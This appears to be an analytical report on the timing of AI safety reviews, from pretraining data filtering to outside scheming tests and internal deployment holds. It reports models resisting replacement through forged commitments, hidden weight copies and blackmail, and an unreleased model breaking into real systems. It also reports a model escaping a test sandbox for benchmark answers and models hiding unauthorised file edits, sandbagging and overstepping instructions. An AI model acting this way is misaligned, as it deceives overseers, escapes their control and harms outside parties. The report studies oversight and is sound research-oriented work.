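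A route of appeal also helps little if reviewers are afraid to use it. In the Splunk survey, 21% of CISOs said they had been pressured not to report a compliance problem, according to Computer Weekly, even though most respondents said they reported to the chief executive. Boeing's reorganisation left a similar problem, because managers kept some control over the pay of employees who acted for the FAA.

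Authority over waivers can give a reviewer power earlier than a veto at launch does, because a project needs a waiver whenever it departs from a requirement, whether during design or the week before a flight. But this works only if somebody recognises the departure. Foam strikes violated a written requirement for years while managers classified them as routine, much as Boeing kept the old hazard rating after making MCAS stronger. The Columbia board wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, because a project that makes that decision itself can avoid asking for a waiver.

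## Safety measures built into pretraining

The earliest plans for an AI model cover its training data and architecture. Developers have usually left most safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, until post-training. If safety measures added then worked as well as earlier ones, reviewers would gain little leverage from seeing the plans before pretraining starts.

### Why safety training at the end can be shallow

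By 2024, there was evidence that late safety training often had only a superficial effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of the open models Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training, and found that the training had mostly changed the first few words of a reply. The safety-trained models began nearly all their refusals with stock phrases such as "I cannot", and text that begins that way rarely goes on to give instructions. Even without safety training, Llama 2's harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% when each reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

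When attackers supplied the first words of a helpful answer to a harmful request, the safety-trained models often continued it. A little fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) also removed the refusals. Qi and colleagues attribute this partly to the training examples. People who write example answers don't normally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the model isn't trained to do this. The researchers warn that such a model can look safe in tests before release, since it refuses when someone simply asks.

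Post-training doesn't have to be this shallow. Qi and colleagues made refusals more robust by adding training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), post-training in stages suppressed harmful text well after the opening words 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. Justifying an earlier start therefore requires direct evidence that early measures add to what post-training can achieve.

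### An experiment on when to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained several models and varied when the safety measures began. They trained each 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. The measures began immediately (0%), after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never (100%). Until the measures began, they trained the models only on text rated as safe, so for the 100% model they left out the harmful text and did nothing else.

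The measures came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025), where they reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%:

- Rewriting. Another language model rewrites harmful pages so that they keep the useful facts but explain why acting on them would be dangerous.
- Refusals. The most harmful pages become short conversations in which someone makes a dangerous request and receives a refusal, with a reason and sometimes a safer suggestion.
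- Warning tags. A special token marks text as potentially unsafe. It has a 5% chance of appearing at each position in a harmful text, so a passage of 200 tokens would contain about ten tags. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, and the probability it gives the tag becomes a rough estimate of how harmful the text is so far.

The researchers generated replies in two ways. In ordinary generation, the model picks each token at random from the ten to which it assigns the highest probability. SafeBeam, the safety-guided method, tracks ten possible continuations at once and discards the half in which a warning tag seems most likely to come next. SafeBeam therefore depends on how well the model has learned to predict the tags.

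The researchers tested the models straight after pretraining, after ordinary instruction training (which included some refusals), and again after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The problems were harmless, but earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. This matters because companies often fine-tune models for their own purposes. In a separate test, the researchers combined each harmful request with a string of characters that a program had optimised to make the model comply.

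| Test | Safest start with ordinary generation | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20%, possibly also 0% | 0% |
| With an optimised string added | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The third row is uncertain because the paper's text and chart caption differ. The safest start after the mathematics training is 20% according to the text, but 0% or 20% according to the caption.

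Judging by the charts, timing made little practical difference at first. The scale for attacks on the instruction-trained models ends at 6%, so most attacks failed regardless of the schedule. After the mathematics training, the scale runs to 60%. A reviewer who tested only the finished model could easily conclude that the early measures were unnecessary, because their clearest benefit appears after someone else modifies the model.

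Starting early did not make the models noticeably less useful. With ordinary generation, the early-start models refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more, but a larger share of their answers were helpful. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

### How much of this is timing?

Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it sees the safety material, which could explain the good results from a 20% or 60% start. They also hypothesize that SafeBeam, which depends on accurate predictions of the warning tags, may work better when the model sees tags from the beginning and gets more practice predicting them.

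A simpler explanation may be that a later start also means less safety data. The 0% model had safety material mixed into all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model into 480 billion and the 60% model into 240 billion. Sam and colleagues respond that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of this material, so timing must matter too. That doesn't quite follow, because safety could peak at some intermediate amount, and the 20% start might happen to come closest to it. Separating the two effects would require giving several models the same amount of safety data at different times.

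Chance may also explain small differences between the 20% and 60% starts. The variation reported for ordinary generation comes from generating the replies five times, so it doesn't show how much two models trained on the same schedule would differ.

Repeating the pretraining would have taken a lot of compute. Each run occupied 32 chips for six or seven days, or about 5,000 chip-hours, while a round of fine-tuning took about 16 chip-hours. This gap of roughly 300 to 1 is larger than Boehm's ratio for software, but it compares two different operations, whereas Boehm's compares the same correction made early and late. The gap explains why a developer who has finished pretraining will nearly always prefer to fix a problem in post-training.

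Reviewers who raise a concern during a long training run may not be too late. Safety measures introduced a fifth of the way through pretraining, or even later, often worked at least as well as measures introduced at the start. But the models in the late-start runs had been trained only on safe text up to that point. None of the four schedules covers a developer who has already trained on unfiltered web pages, so someone still has to decide before training starts what text to exclude.

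### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Sam and colleagues tested safety in a broad sense and say that specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, probably need additional measures. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with questions on related but harmless topics, such as laboratory methods for studying viruses.

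The filter first checks each document for terms on a list. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classifies the rest as documents to keep or remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skips the second step and removes every document with two or more of the terms, including many harmless ones about biology.

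The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. On questions without visible answer choices, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. (The researchers had to discard many of the original multiple-choice questions, because a model could get 46% right by always choosing the longest answer.)

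Before any tampering, filtering was about as effective as the best post-training method, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training protection, while it left the filtered models as ignorant of those topics as before. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training defences had withstood.

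This is strong evidence for acting before pretraining, at least if the developer plans to publish the weights. The protection isn't permanent, though. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the difficulty to be finding good training material. An earlier group spent more than $200,000 producing the test questions and documents used in the study, and actually dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

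### What filtering doesn't prevent

A model can use information in its prompt even if it never learned that information in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A model with web search could find such passages itself. Post-training made models worse at using dangerous text they were given, and combining it with filtering worked best overall. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the information.

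The researchers point out that this weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. Such a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then give approved scientists a database to use with it. The company would then control who gets the knowledge by deciding who can use the database, and it could reverse those decisions.

Filtering also seems much less effective against bad tendencies, such as writing abuse or trying to help with any request. Filtering out toxic text in earlier experiments sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without specialised knowledge. A model may also need to have seen some harmful requests to recognise and refuse them. Sam and colleagues' results fit this idea. With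 ordinary generation, the model that had never seen the harmful text was less safe than those that saw it in rewritten form partway through training.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found another gap in data filtering. They built an artificial world of drugs and effects. Stating that drug B causes heart failure counted as safe, since a patient might ask about side effects, but telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure counted as harmful. They removed every harmful example and trained small models on the rest. The models still gave harmful answers to 31% of requests when the attacker wrote the first word of the reply, and to 43% after harmless fine-tuning, evidently because they had learned to reverse the safe facts.

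Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both attack rates close to zero, but it also cut the models' accuracy on ordinary medical questions from 73% to 54%. Li and colleagues did better by inserting a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", at regular intervals in the training text, which taught the model to judge its own writing as it wrote. The attack rates fell to 8% and 2% with no loss of accuracy. A larger model trained on real web text also became more resistant to attacks, though at 1.7 billion parameters it was tiny by commercial standards.

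A reviewer who checks a filtered training dataset has to ask what a model could work out from the remaining text. This is much harder to answer than whether the filter removed what it was supposed to, and there may be no good answer until someone has trained a small model on the data and tested it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a model more than 400 times larger than O'Brien's. Moonshot described the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as its most capable open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot first removed material related to cyberattacks from training.

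According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters, Moonshot also removed such material from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

Moonshot published a comparison with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test asks a model to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
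|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

One likely reason is that hacking and programming overlap. To exploit a flaw, a model has to understand how a program works, and Moonshot wanted to keep that ability. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Another may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking before the cuts began. Both problems resemble those in the smaller experiments, where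 a model could put safe knowledge to harmful use and a filter worked best when applied from the start of training.

Moonshot's stated aim was the fairly modest one of not publishing weights that extended the limit of what freely available models could do in cyberattacks. By its own figures it succeeded, because the released model did not overtake DeepSeek's, as the uncut version would have. But this standard loosens whenever another company publishes a more capable model. If one scores 95%, Moonshot could release a model that scores 94% and still meet the standard. Meeting it also doesn't establish that a score of 81% is safe.

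It is unclear how easily somebody could train the missing skill back into the model. O'Brien's filtered models had almost none of the relevant knowledge to build on, while K3.1 Pro already solves four out of five tasks. Hackers can also check immediately whether an attack on a program works, so good training data may be easier to produce than in biology.

Moonshot seems to have made the decision itself, though it had reasons to expect scrutiny. In August, K3 had escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. The week before the new model's launch, China proposed controls on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, InternetUA reported. Whatever its motive, Moonshot acted while it could still change what the model practised.

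### Reasoning that people can read

Developers also have to choose the architecture before pretraining, including whether the model will reason in readable text or in internal states (lists of numbers). Internal reasoning may allow longer chains of steps, but a monitor can't read it directly.

Korbak et al. and Feakins et al. want developers to weigh this choice in advance. These are recommendations rather than records of a review, so they can't show whether a company would give up a more capable design because a reviewer objected.

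The case against internal reasoning is also not entirely clear. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared models that reasoned in text with models that reasoned internally, on mathematics and question-answering tasks, and found that internal reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor. The difficulty depended on the task and the monitor. Researchers can inspect internal reasoning in at least two ways. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise certain patterns in the model's internal numbers, or use a decoder to translate those numbers into approximate text.

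That is a reason not to reject every such design in advance, but it is not enough to approve one. A monitor that works on mathematics questions may not detect a model planning to deceive its users. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of the controls AI vendors offer, describes monitoring internal states as still at the research stage.

Pretraining data might make such monitoring easier. Sam and colleagues trained probes to tell safe text from harmful text using their models' internal states. The probes did best on models that had seen warning tags from the beginning. The models were reading ordinary web text, so the result isn't evidence that a probe could follow a chain of internal reasoning. Still, it suggests a developer who wants to monitor internal states should consider the training data and the architecture together.

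A model's readable reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. Even a model with a suitable architecture can become harder to read during later training. Korbak and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning usually rewards the model for reaching a correct result, whether or not a person can follow the steps. If developers also penalise suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write more innocent-looking text without behaving any better. Even using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks could have a similar effect over several generations of models, because the remaining faults are the ones the monitor missed.

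Product choices can also keep outside reviewers from seeing a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* found that Anthropic could return a model's full reasoning to customers, while OpenAI provided only summaries. Google showed the reasoning in its own console but not to software that connected to the model directly. A company could change these choices fairly quickly, but if it has built a model that reasons internally, there may be no readable text to disclose.

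A useful review of this choice would probably start with small models, as the Olmo team did with its recipe. The developer could use them to compare two forms of reasoning, including how often a monitor catches planted misbehaviour in each. The reviewers could then approve the large run, provided its reasoning stays as easy to monitor as the small model's. They would have to repeat the test after reinforcement learning, or their approval could go out of date, as the hazard rating for MCAS did.

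## Testing an unfinished model: Claude Opus 4

Reviewers can test snapshots of a model during post-training, when the developer can still change its behaviour without repeating pretraining. The best-documented example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with the model, covers tests of several snapshots and the finished model. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research to look for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it internally or externally.

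### What Apollo found

Apollo tests for scheming, where a model deceives the people in charge of it to pursue a goal. It gives the model a role at an invented company, along with files and tools, and records what the model does. In one scenario, the company is about to replace the model with one that has a different goal, and the model can access the server meant for its successor's weights. In another, the model must answer questions after learning that a high score would lead people to remove some of its knowledge.

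Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published in June 2025, describes three versions of the instructions. In the "strong nudge" version, Apollo gives the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and tells it that nothing else matters. With no nudge, the model gets only the goal. In the question-answering scenario, Apollo also tried giving it no goal. A model that deceives after a strong nudge may only be taking its instructions too literally, but if it deceives without any goal, the deception has to come from something it learned in training.

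The snapshot deceived more than any leading model Apollo had studied before, and it schemed at least occasionally in almost every scenario, even without prompting. In the most extreme run, set at a fictional farming company, it forged a binding commitment to its preferred animal-welfare policy, with signatures from regulators and shareholders. It also drafted a press release, saved hidden copies of model files, and wrote a program to restore them if anyone deleted them, though the program contained a mistake and would probably have failed. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

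Apollo later became unsure whether its advice had been too cautious. It hadn't known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards Anthropic planned, and behaviour at an invented company is weak evidence about real use. It thought it would have been better to recommend finding the cause and doing more safety training before deploying the model.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had already seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed Apollo's results largely to a fault that made the snapshot follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a customer sends with each request. Given a system prompt to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, early snapshots tried to find a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material. They also complied in almost every case with system prompts to promote sham medical products.

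While investigating, Anthropic found that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Sam Bowman, who worked on the assessment at Anthropic, wrote on the day of the release that a colleague had noticed the omission and the cause was at least partly "a typo in a configuration file". Restoring the dataset did not fully solve the problem, and Anthropic also made several other kinds of changes to post-training. The finished model promoted sham medical products about as rarely as earlier Claude models did. It still followed some harmful system prompts, but usually only if an attacker had also written the beginning of its reply.

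Anthropic has not published how much each change contributed. The effect of Apollo's review is also hard to judge, since Anthropic's staff were finding the same problems themselves, but Apollo at least confirmed them. Dates in the published transcripts suggest that Apollo tested the snapshot in late April, about three weeks before the release. These dates may not be exact, because Apollo gives its scenarios believable dates. If they are roughly right, even this "early" test came near the end of the project, though still in time for more post-training.

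Anthropic was less successful with a problem it tackled later. If the model believed it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers without permission, it would usually continue the escape. Ordinary training did little to discourage this. Anthropic added specific training against it only very late, and the behaviour largely remained in the released model. The company considered the danger small because it trusted its security and the model rarely started an escape. The two problems may have differed in difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but the result is what one would expect if late repairs get fewer attempts.

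A third problem came from the pretraining data, which included about 150,000 published transcripts from an Anthropic experiment on deceptive AI, without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. An early snapshot sometimes behaved as if the fiction were real, and referred to a chicken company from the experiment. Removing the transcripts would have meant repeating pretraining, so Anthropic instead trained the model on an earlier Claude model's answers to the same prompts, which mostly stopped the behaviour. But Anthropic could no longer rely on tests based on that experiment, because the model had been trained on the material.

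### Whether the repair worked

Apollo had no power to stop the release. Anthropic's release rules required tests for specific dangers, such as help with weapons and hacking, and did not treat Apollo's advice as grounds for blocking a release. Anthropic never released the snapshot Apollo tested, so strictly speaking it did not overrule the advice on external deployment. Staff used some versions of the model before launch, but it is unclear whether they used that snapshot.

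At launch, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It said that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios, and based this mainly on its own automated audits. In these audits, a second AI model starts from one of 207 human-written instructions, invents a situation, writes the system prompt, and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. Another model then scores the conversation for signs of deception, self-preservation and other faults. Anthropic ran 414 of these conversations with the finished model.

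Several critics thought Anthropic should have sent the finished model back to Apollo. The newsletter issue *AISN 56 Google Releases Veo 3* noted that Anthropic did not appear to have done so. The complaint was reasonable, because the simplest way to check whether a model has been fixed is to repeat the test it failed.

Apollo did test the released model, but only after launch, in late May if the transcript dates are right. Apollo Research compared it with the snapshot on seven tasks:

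| Instructions | Tasks with less scheming | Tasks with more scheming | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong nudge | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| No nudge or no goal | 5 | 1 | About half |

The repair therefore worked in part, lowering the rate of scheming in the more worrying setting, where nobody had pushed the model to do it. But the lower rate was still above that of every Sonnet model, Anthropic's smaller line, so Anthropic's launch statement was too favourable if "other deployed models" meant its own. The statement may have been fairer as a comparison with the whole industry. Apollo found that more capable models schemed more on average, and it had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it called the snapshot the worst it had seen.

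The strong-nudge result doesn't fit well with Anthropic's explanation. If obedience to harmful instructions had caused most of the scheming, training the model to resist them should have helped when the instructions were strongest. One possible reason it didn't is that many of the goals in Apollo's tests, such as spreading renewable energy, sound harmless. A model that has learned to resist harmful instructions might still pursue one of these goals too far.

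### When test results guide training

Testing a snapshot early is useful because the developer can act on the results. But acting on them makes the same test weaker evidence about the finished model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all situations, and a test of 100 scenarios correctly finds misbehavior in 20 of them. The developer then trains the model on those scenarios until it misbehaves in only 2. In other situations the rate may have dropped only to 15%, and the developer would need new scenarios to find out.

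Choosing between snapshots can mislead a developer even if it never trains on the test. Suppose that ten snapshots all misbehave in 10% of situations, and that their scores on 100 scenarios differ only by chance. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100}} = 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. The best of the ten will then typically score about 5% or 6%. A developer that releases this snapshot will think it has nearly halved the problem, when it has only picked the luckiest result.

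Anthropic did use some of its audit results in training. In an appendix to its report on Opus 4's sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) explains that the results mainly affected broad choices, such as how much training to devote to avoiding harm and how much to emphasize the handling of system prompts. As an experiment, the company also made a few dozen training prompts with the tool it used for the automated audits.

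Anthropic was confident that these prompts had not spoiled the audits, for four reasons. There were too few to teach the model much about the tests, and they had no noticeable effect even on the behaviours they targeted. The investigating model invents new situations during each audit, so learning to behave well in a few of them wouldn't help much. Anthropic also added dozens of new audit instructions after making the prompts.

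The lack of any noticeable effect is the best of these reasons, although it also means the prompts fixed nothing. That reason hardly applies to the broad choices, which presumably did change the model. Training meant to improve a model's behavior in general is less likely to fit one test too closely, but a developer that keeps adjusting the training until the audits look good could still end up with a model that behaves better in the audits than elsewhere.

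Soon after the launch, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that a developer who keeps testing and correcting a model until it passes is certain to release a model that passes, whether or not it is safe. A deceptive model that recognised the tests could pass, and so could a model that behaved well only in situations like those tested. nostalgebraist wanted Anthropic to hold some tests back until the end and to have an outside group run tests like Apollo's on the finished model.

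Anthropic employees replied that the description was partly wrong, because their tests mostly searched for new ways to provoke bad behaviour rather than repeating a fixed list. One of them conceded that this only postpones the problem, since a company could still adjust a model until its best search methods found nothing. A co-author of the assessment said the team had not strictly separated the tests that guided training from those that judged the result, though it gave less weight to tests it had used heavily in training. Both stressed that they had not offered the assessment as proof that the model was safe, and the first said the case for safety rested mainly on the model's limited ability to do serious harm.

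The employee also described a problem that the team had deliberately not trained away. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, and it must choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. According to the system card, the finished model chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when its replacement shared its values. The team did not understand why. The only specific remedy was to train the model on near copies of the scenario, which the employee considered "an unacceptably narrow patch". Forgoing that training kept the test informative, but Anthropic released a model with a known fault. That was probably the better choice, because the patch could have hidden the fault without removing its cause.

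Apollo's tests avoided much of this difficulty. Anthropic says that Apollo did not share the tests' full details, so the company would have had difficulty training the model on them, even unintentionally. Apollo's later comparison is therefore better evidence about the repair than Anthropic's own audits. But if a finished model fails a test of this kind and the developer goes back to training, the test has begun to guide training, and the developer needs a new one for the next attempt.

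### An early snapshot or the final model

An early test leaves time to fix problems, but it examines a version that nobody will use and can raise false alarms. Bowman wrote that models are erratic before fine-tuning is finished, so someone looking for bad behaviour will find "everything and nothing". Some early snapshots of Opus 4 claimed to want to end human civilisation, while others had sillier goals, and most of this disappeared with further training. The developer would soon stop listening to a reviewer who objected to every such finding, just as programmers stopped paying attention to the scanners that raised too many false alarms.

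Testing the final model avoids this drawback, but it delays the release if the reviewers need more time, and some outside testers get only days. It may also miss something that earlier snapshots would have revealed. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model could pass every final test if it chose its moments well and people couldn't follow its reasoning, but that it might still make mistakes that give it away partway through training. The researcher who co-wrote Anthropic's assessment made a similar argument in Opus 4's favour, that if it had been hiding its goals, some earlier version would very likely have slipped up. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it has an interest in the answer because it plans to offer such assessments.

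Apollo proposes three levels of access for outsiders. They could test snapshots, inspect the data and tasks used in training, or review a record of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. The record would help with the problem nostalgebraist described. A developer may have a good reason for each correction, but after dozens of them it may have selected a model that merely looks good. Someone who tests only the final version can't tell how many corrections the developer made. Most of this work could happen alongside training, so Apollo doesn't expect it to delay releases. But developers would have to show outsiders some of their most valuable secrets, so Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small portions of the data.

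OpenAI has given outside testers early snapshots of its models since GPT-4. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that for GPT-5 some testers also received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay its testers whatever they find, but they need its written approval before they publish, and their contracts treat the output of unreleased snapshots as confidential. Early access on these terms gives testers time to be useful but little leverage, because a tester who finds a serious fault in a snapshot can warn OpenAI but needs permission to warn anyone else. Apollo likewise needed Anthropic's permission to publish its comparison of the two versions of Opus 4.

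OpenAI's clearest example of outside advice that changed something comes from gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. Outside reviewers suggested improvements to OpenAI's estimate of how dangerous the model could become if criminals retrained it. OpenAI adopted some of these suggestions, which improved the test but didn't change the model.

Outside testing of unreleased versions continued in 2026. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including a snapshot of an unreleased Claude model, would sabotage safety research. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists six models that Apollo examined between February and July 2026. Apollo had nearly final versions of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5, it had a version representative of the final model and earlier snapshots for comparison. None of the six entries mentions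 a change to a model's training as a result of Apollo's testing. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4 is a clearer case of outside review changing training, though it came after the model's release. METR asked how Anthropic had trained the model's written reasoning. The training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there, which would make its reasoning a less reliable guide for monitors. Anthropic says METR's questions exposed internal miscommunication about this and helped speed up changes in its practices. The changes came too late for Opus 4, but by the time the report appeared in October, Anthropic had moved away from this kind of training in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

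## A review before staff could use the model: Claude Mythos Preview

By the time a developer reviews a model for public release, the model may have been working inside the company for weeks. Anthropic gave selected outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its own staff had been using early versions since 24 February. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the model, describes heavy internal use for writing code, generating data, research, security and training other models, in some cases without frequent human involvement. If the model had tended to damage the systems it worked on, it could have done so for six weeks before a review in April.

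Some models never get a release review because the developer never releases them. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company is keeping for internal use.

### Harm outside the company before release

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner,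 Irregular, had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Two of the four incidents clearly involved unreleased models. One was a research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into a real company's application, using well-known techniques such as reading passwords from an exposed page. It stopped when it worked out the target was real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same session, the model usually continued the attack. The other was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic discovered this about seven months later.

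A review before public release could not have prevented either break-in, since both happened during a partner's tests. A review before staff use might not have prevented them either. Testers run these exercises without the usual filters to learn what the model itself can do, so an early test of a dangerous ability can cause harm if the test environment isn't secure. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. It paused some tests and, for several weeks, some training of unreleased models. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August.

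### The 24-hour hold

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could therefore immediately use an early snapshot in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a model can edit files and run commands. In auto mode, the model does this without a person approving each step.

Results during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be much more capable than earlier models. Anthropic worried that if the model was misaligned, or acting against its developer's intentions, it could do damage from inside the company's systems. For the first time, the company kept a new model out of Claude Code and similar tools for 24 hours while specialists examined it. Only a small testing group had access during that time.

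The specialists worked in alignment, security, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, several of them on how the model tended to behave. An AI auditor put the model through invented situations, much as in the tests of Opus 4, and the team also ran a version in which they suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They gave the model a week's worth of real prompts that staff had written for coding agents and reviewed its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

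Other assessments tested whether the model could hide misbehaviour if it tried. They covered how well it could get around safeguards, whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning.

The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. But the model was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It sometimes claimed to have taken steps it hadn't, and on difficult mathematics it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team recommended going ahead, research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and the first early version entered internal use on 24 February.

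The hold worked as a gate, because the model stayed out of the tools until research leadership had reviewed the findings. The reviewers didn't have to persuade anyone to interrupt work that had already started, which the studies of failing projects found to be harder. But Anthropic's account does not specify what result would have kept the model blocked. The recommendation was favourable, so there is no way to know whether the leadership would have accepted an unfavourable one.

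### What the review missed

Anthropic reported that the hold did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later, monitored internal use. It counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. While preparing code for a member of staff, the model published internal technical material on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, against that person's wishes. It searched for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and sometimes found them. In rare cases it hid what it had done, for instance by editing files without permission and keeping those changes out of the project's history.

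Anthropic thinks the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. The company acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

It gives three reasons for the failure. One is that many of the worst behaviours were rare and occurred in very long sessions, which the AI auditor finds hard to imitate. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion $p$ of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ sessions is

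$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Anthropic observed the model breaking a rule and then trying to conceal it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. In Claude Code, its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one case at these rates.

| Sessions examined | Occurs in 1 of 100,000 | Occurs in 1 of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
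| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Anthropic's full assessment of the model continued throughout post-training and produced tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. One day of testing presumably produced far fewer. Testers can improve their chances of finding bad behaviour by choosing situations likely to provoke it, but only if the test can recreate those situations. A million short conversations may not reveal misbehaviour that appears only after hours of work on a computer connected to a network.

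Anthropic also found that restricting access made the test less realistic. Keeping most staff away from the model limited the damage it could do, but also meant that the model handled few of the varied tasks those staff would later give it. The week of real prompts was probably the closest the review came to ordinary use, though staff had presumably written those prompts for weaker models and would give Mythos Preview harder tasks.

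The remaining reason is that a 24-hour limit encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

A week-long hold would have allowed time for more transcripts and subtler tests, but the auditor would still have struggled to imitate long sessions, and the testing group would have been just as small. The review came early enough to protect Anthropic's systems, and the leadership could have acted on a warning. Its main weakness was that it did not test the model in the situations where the model later misbehaved.

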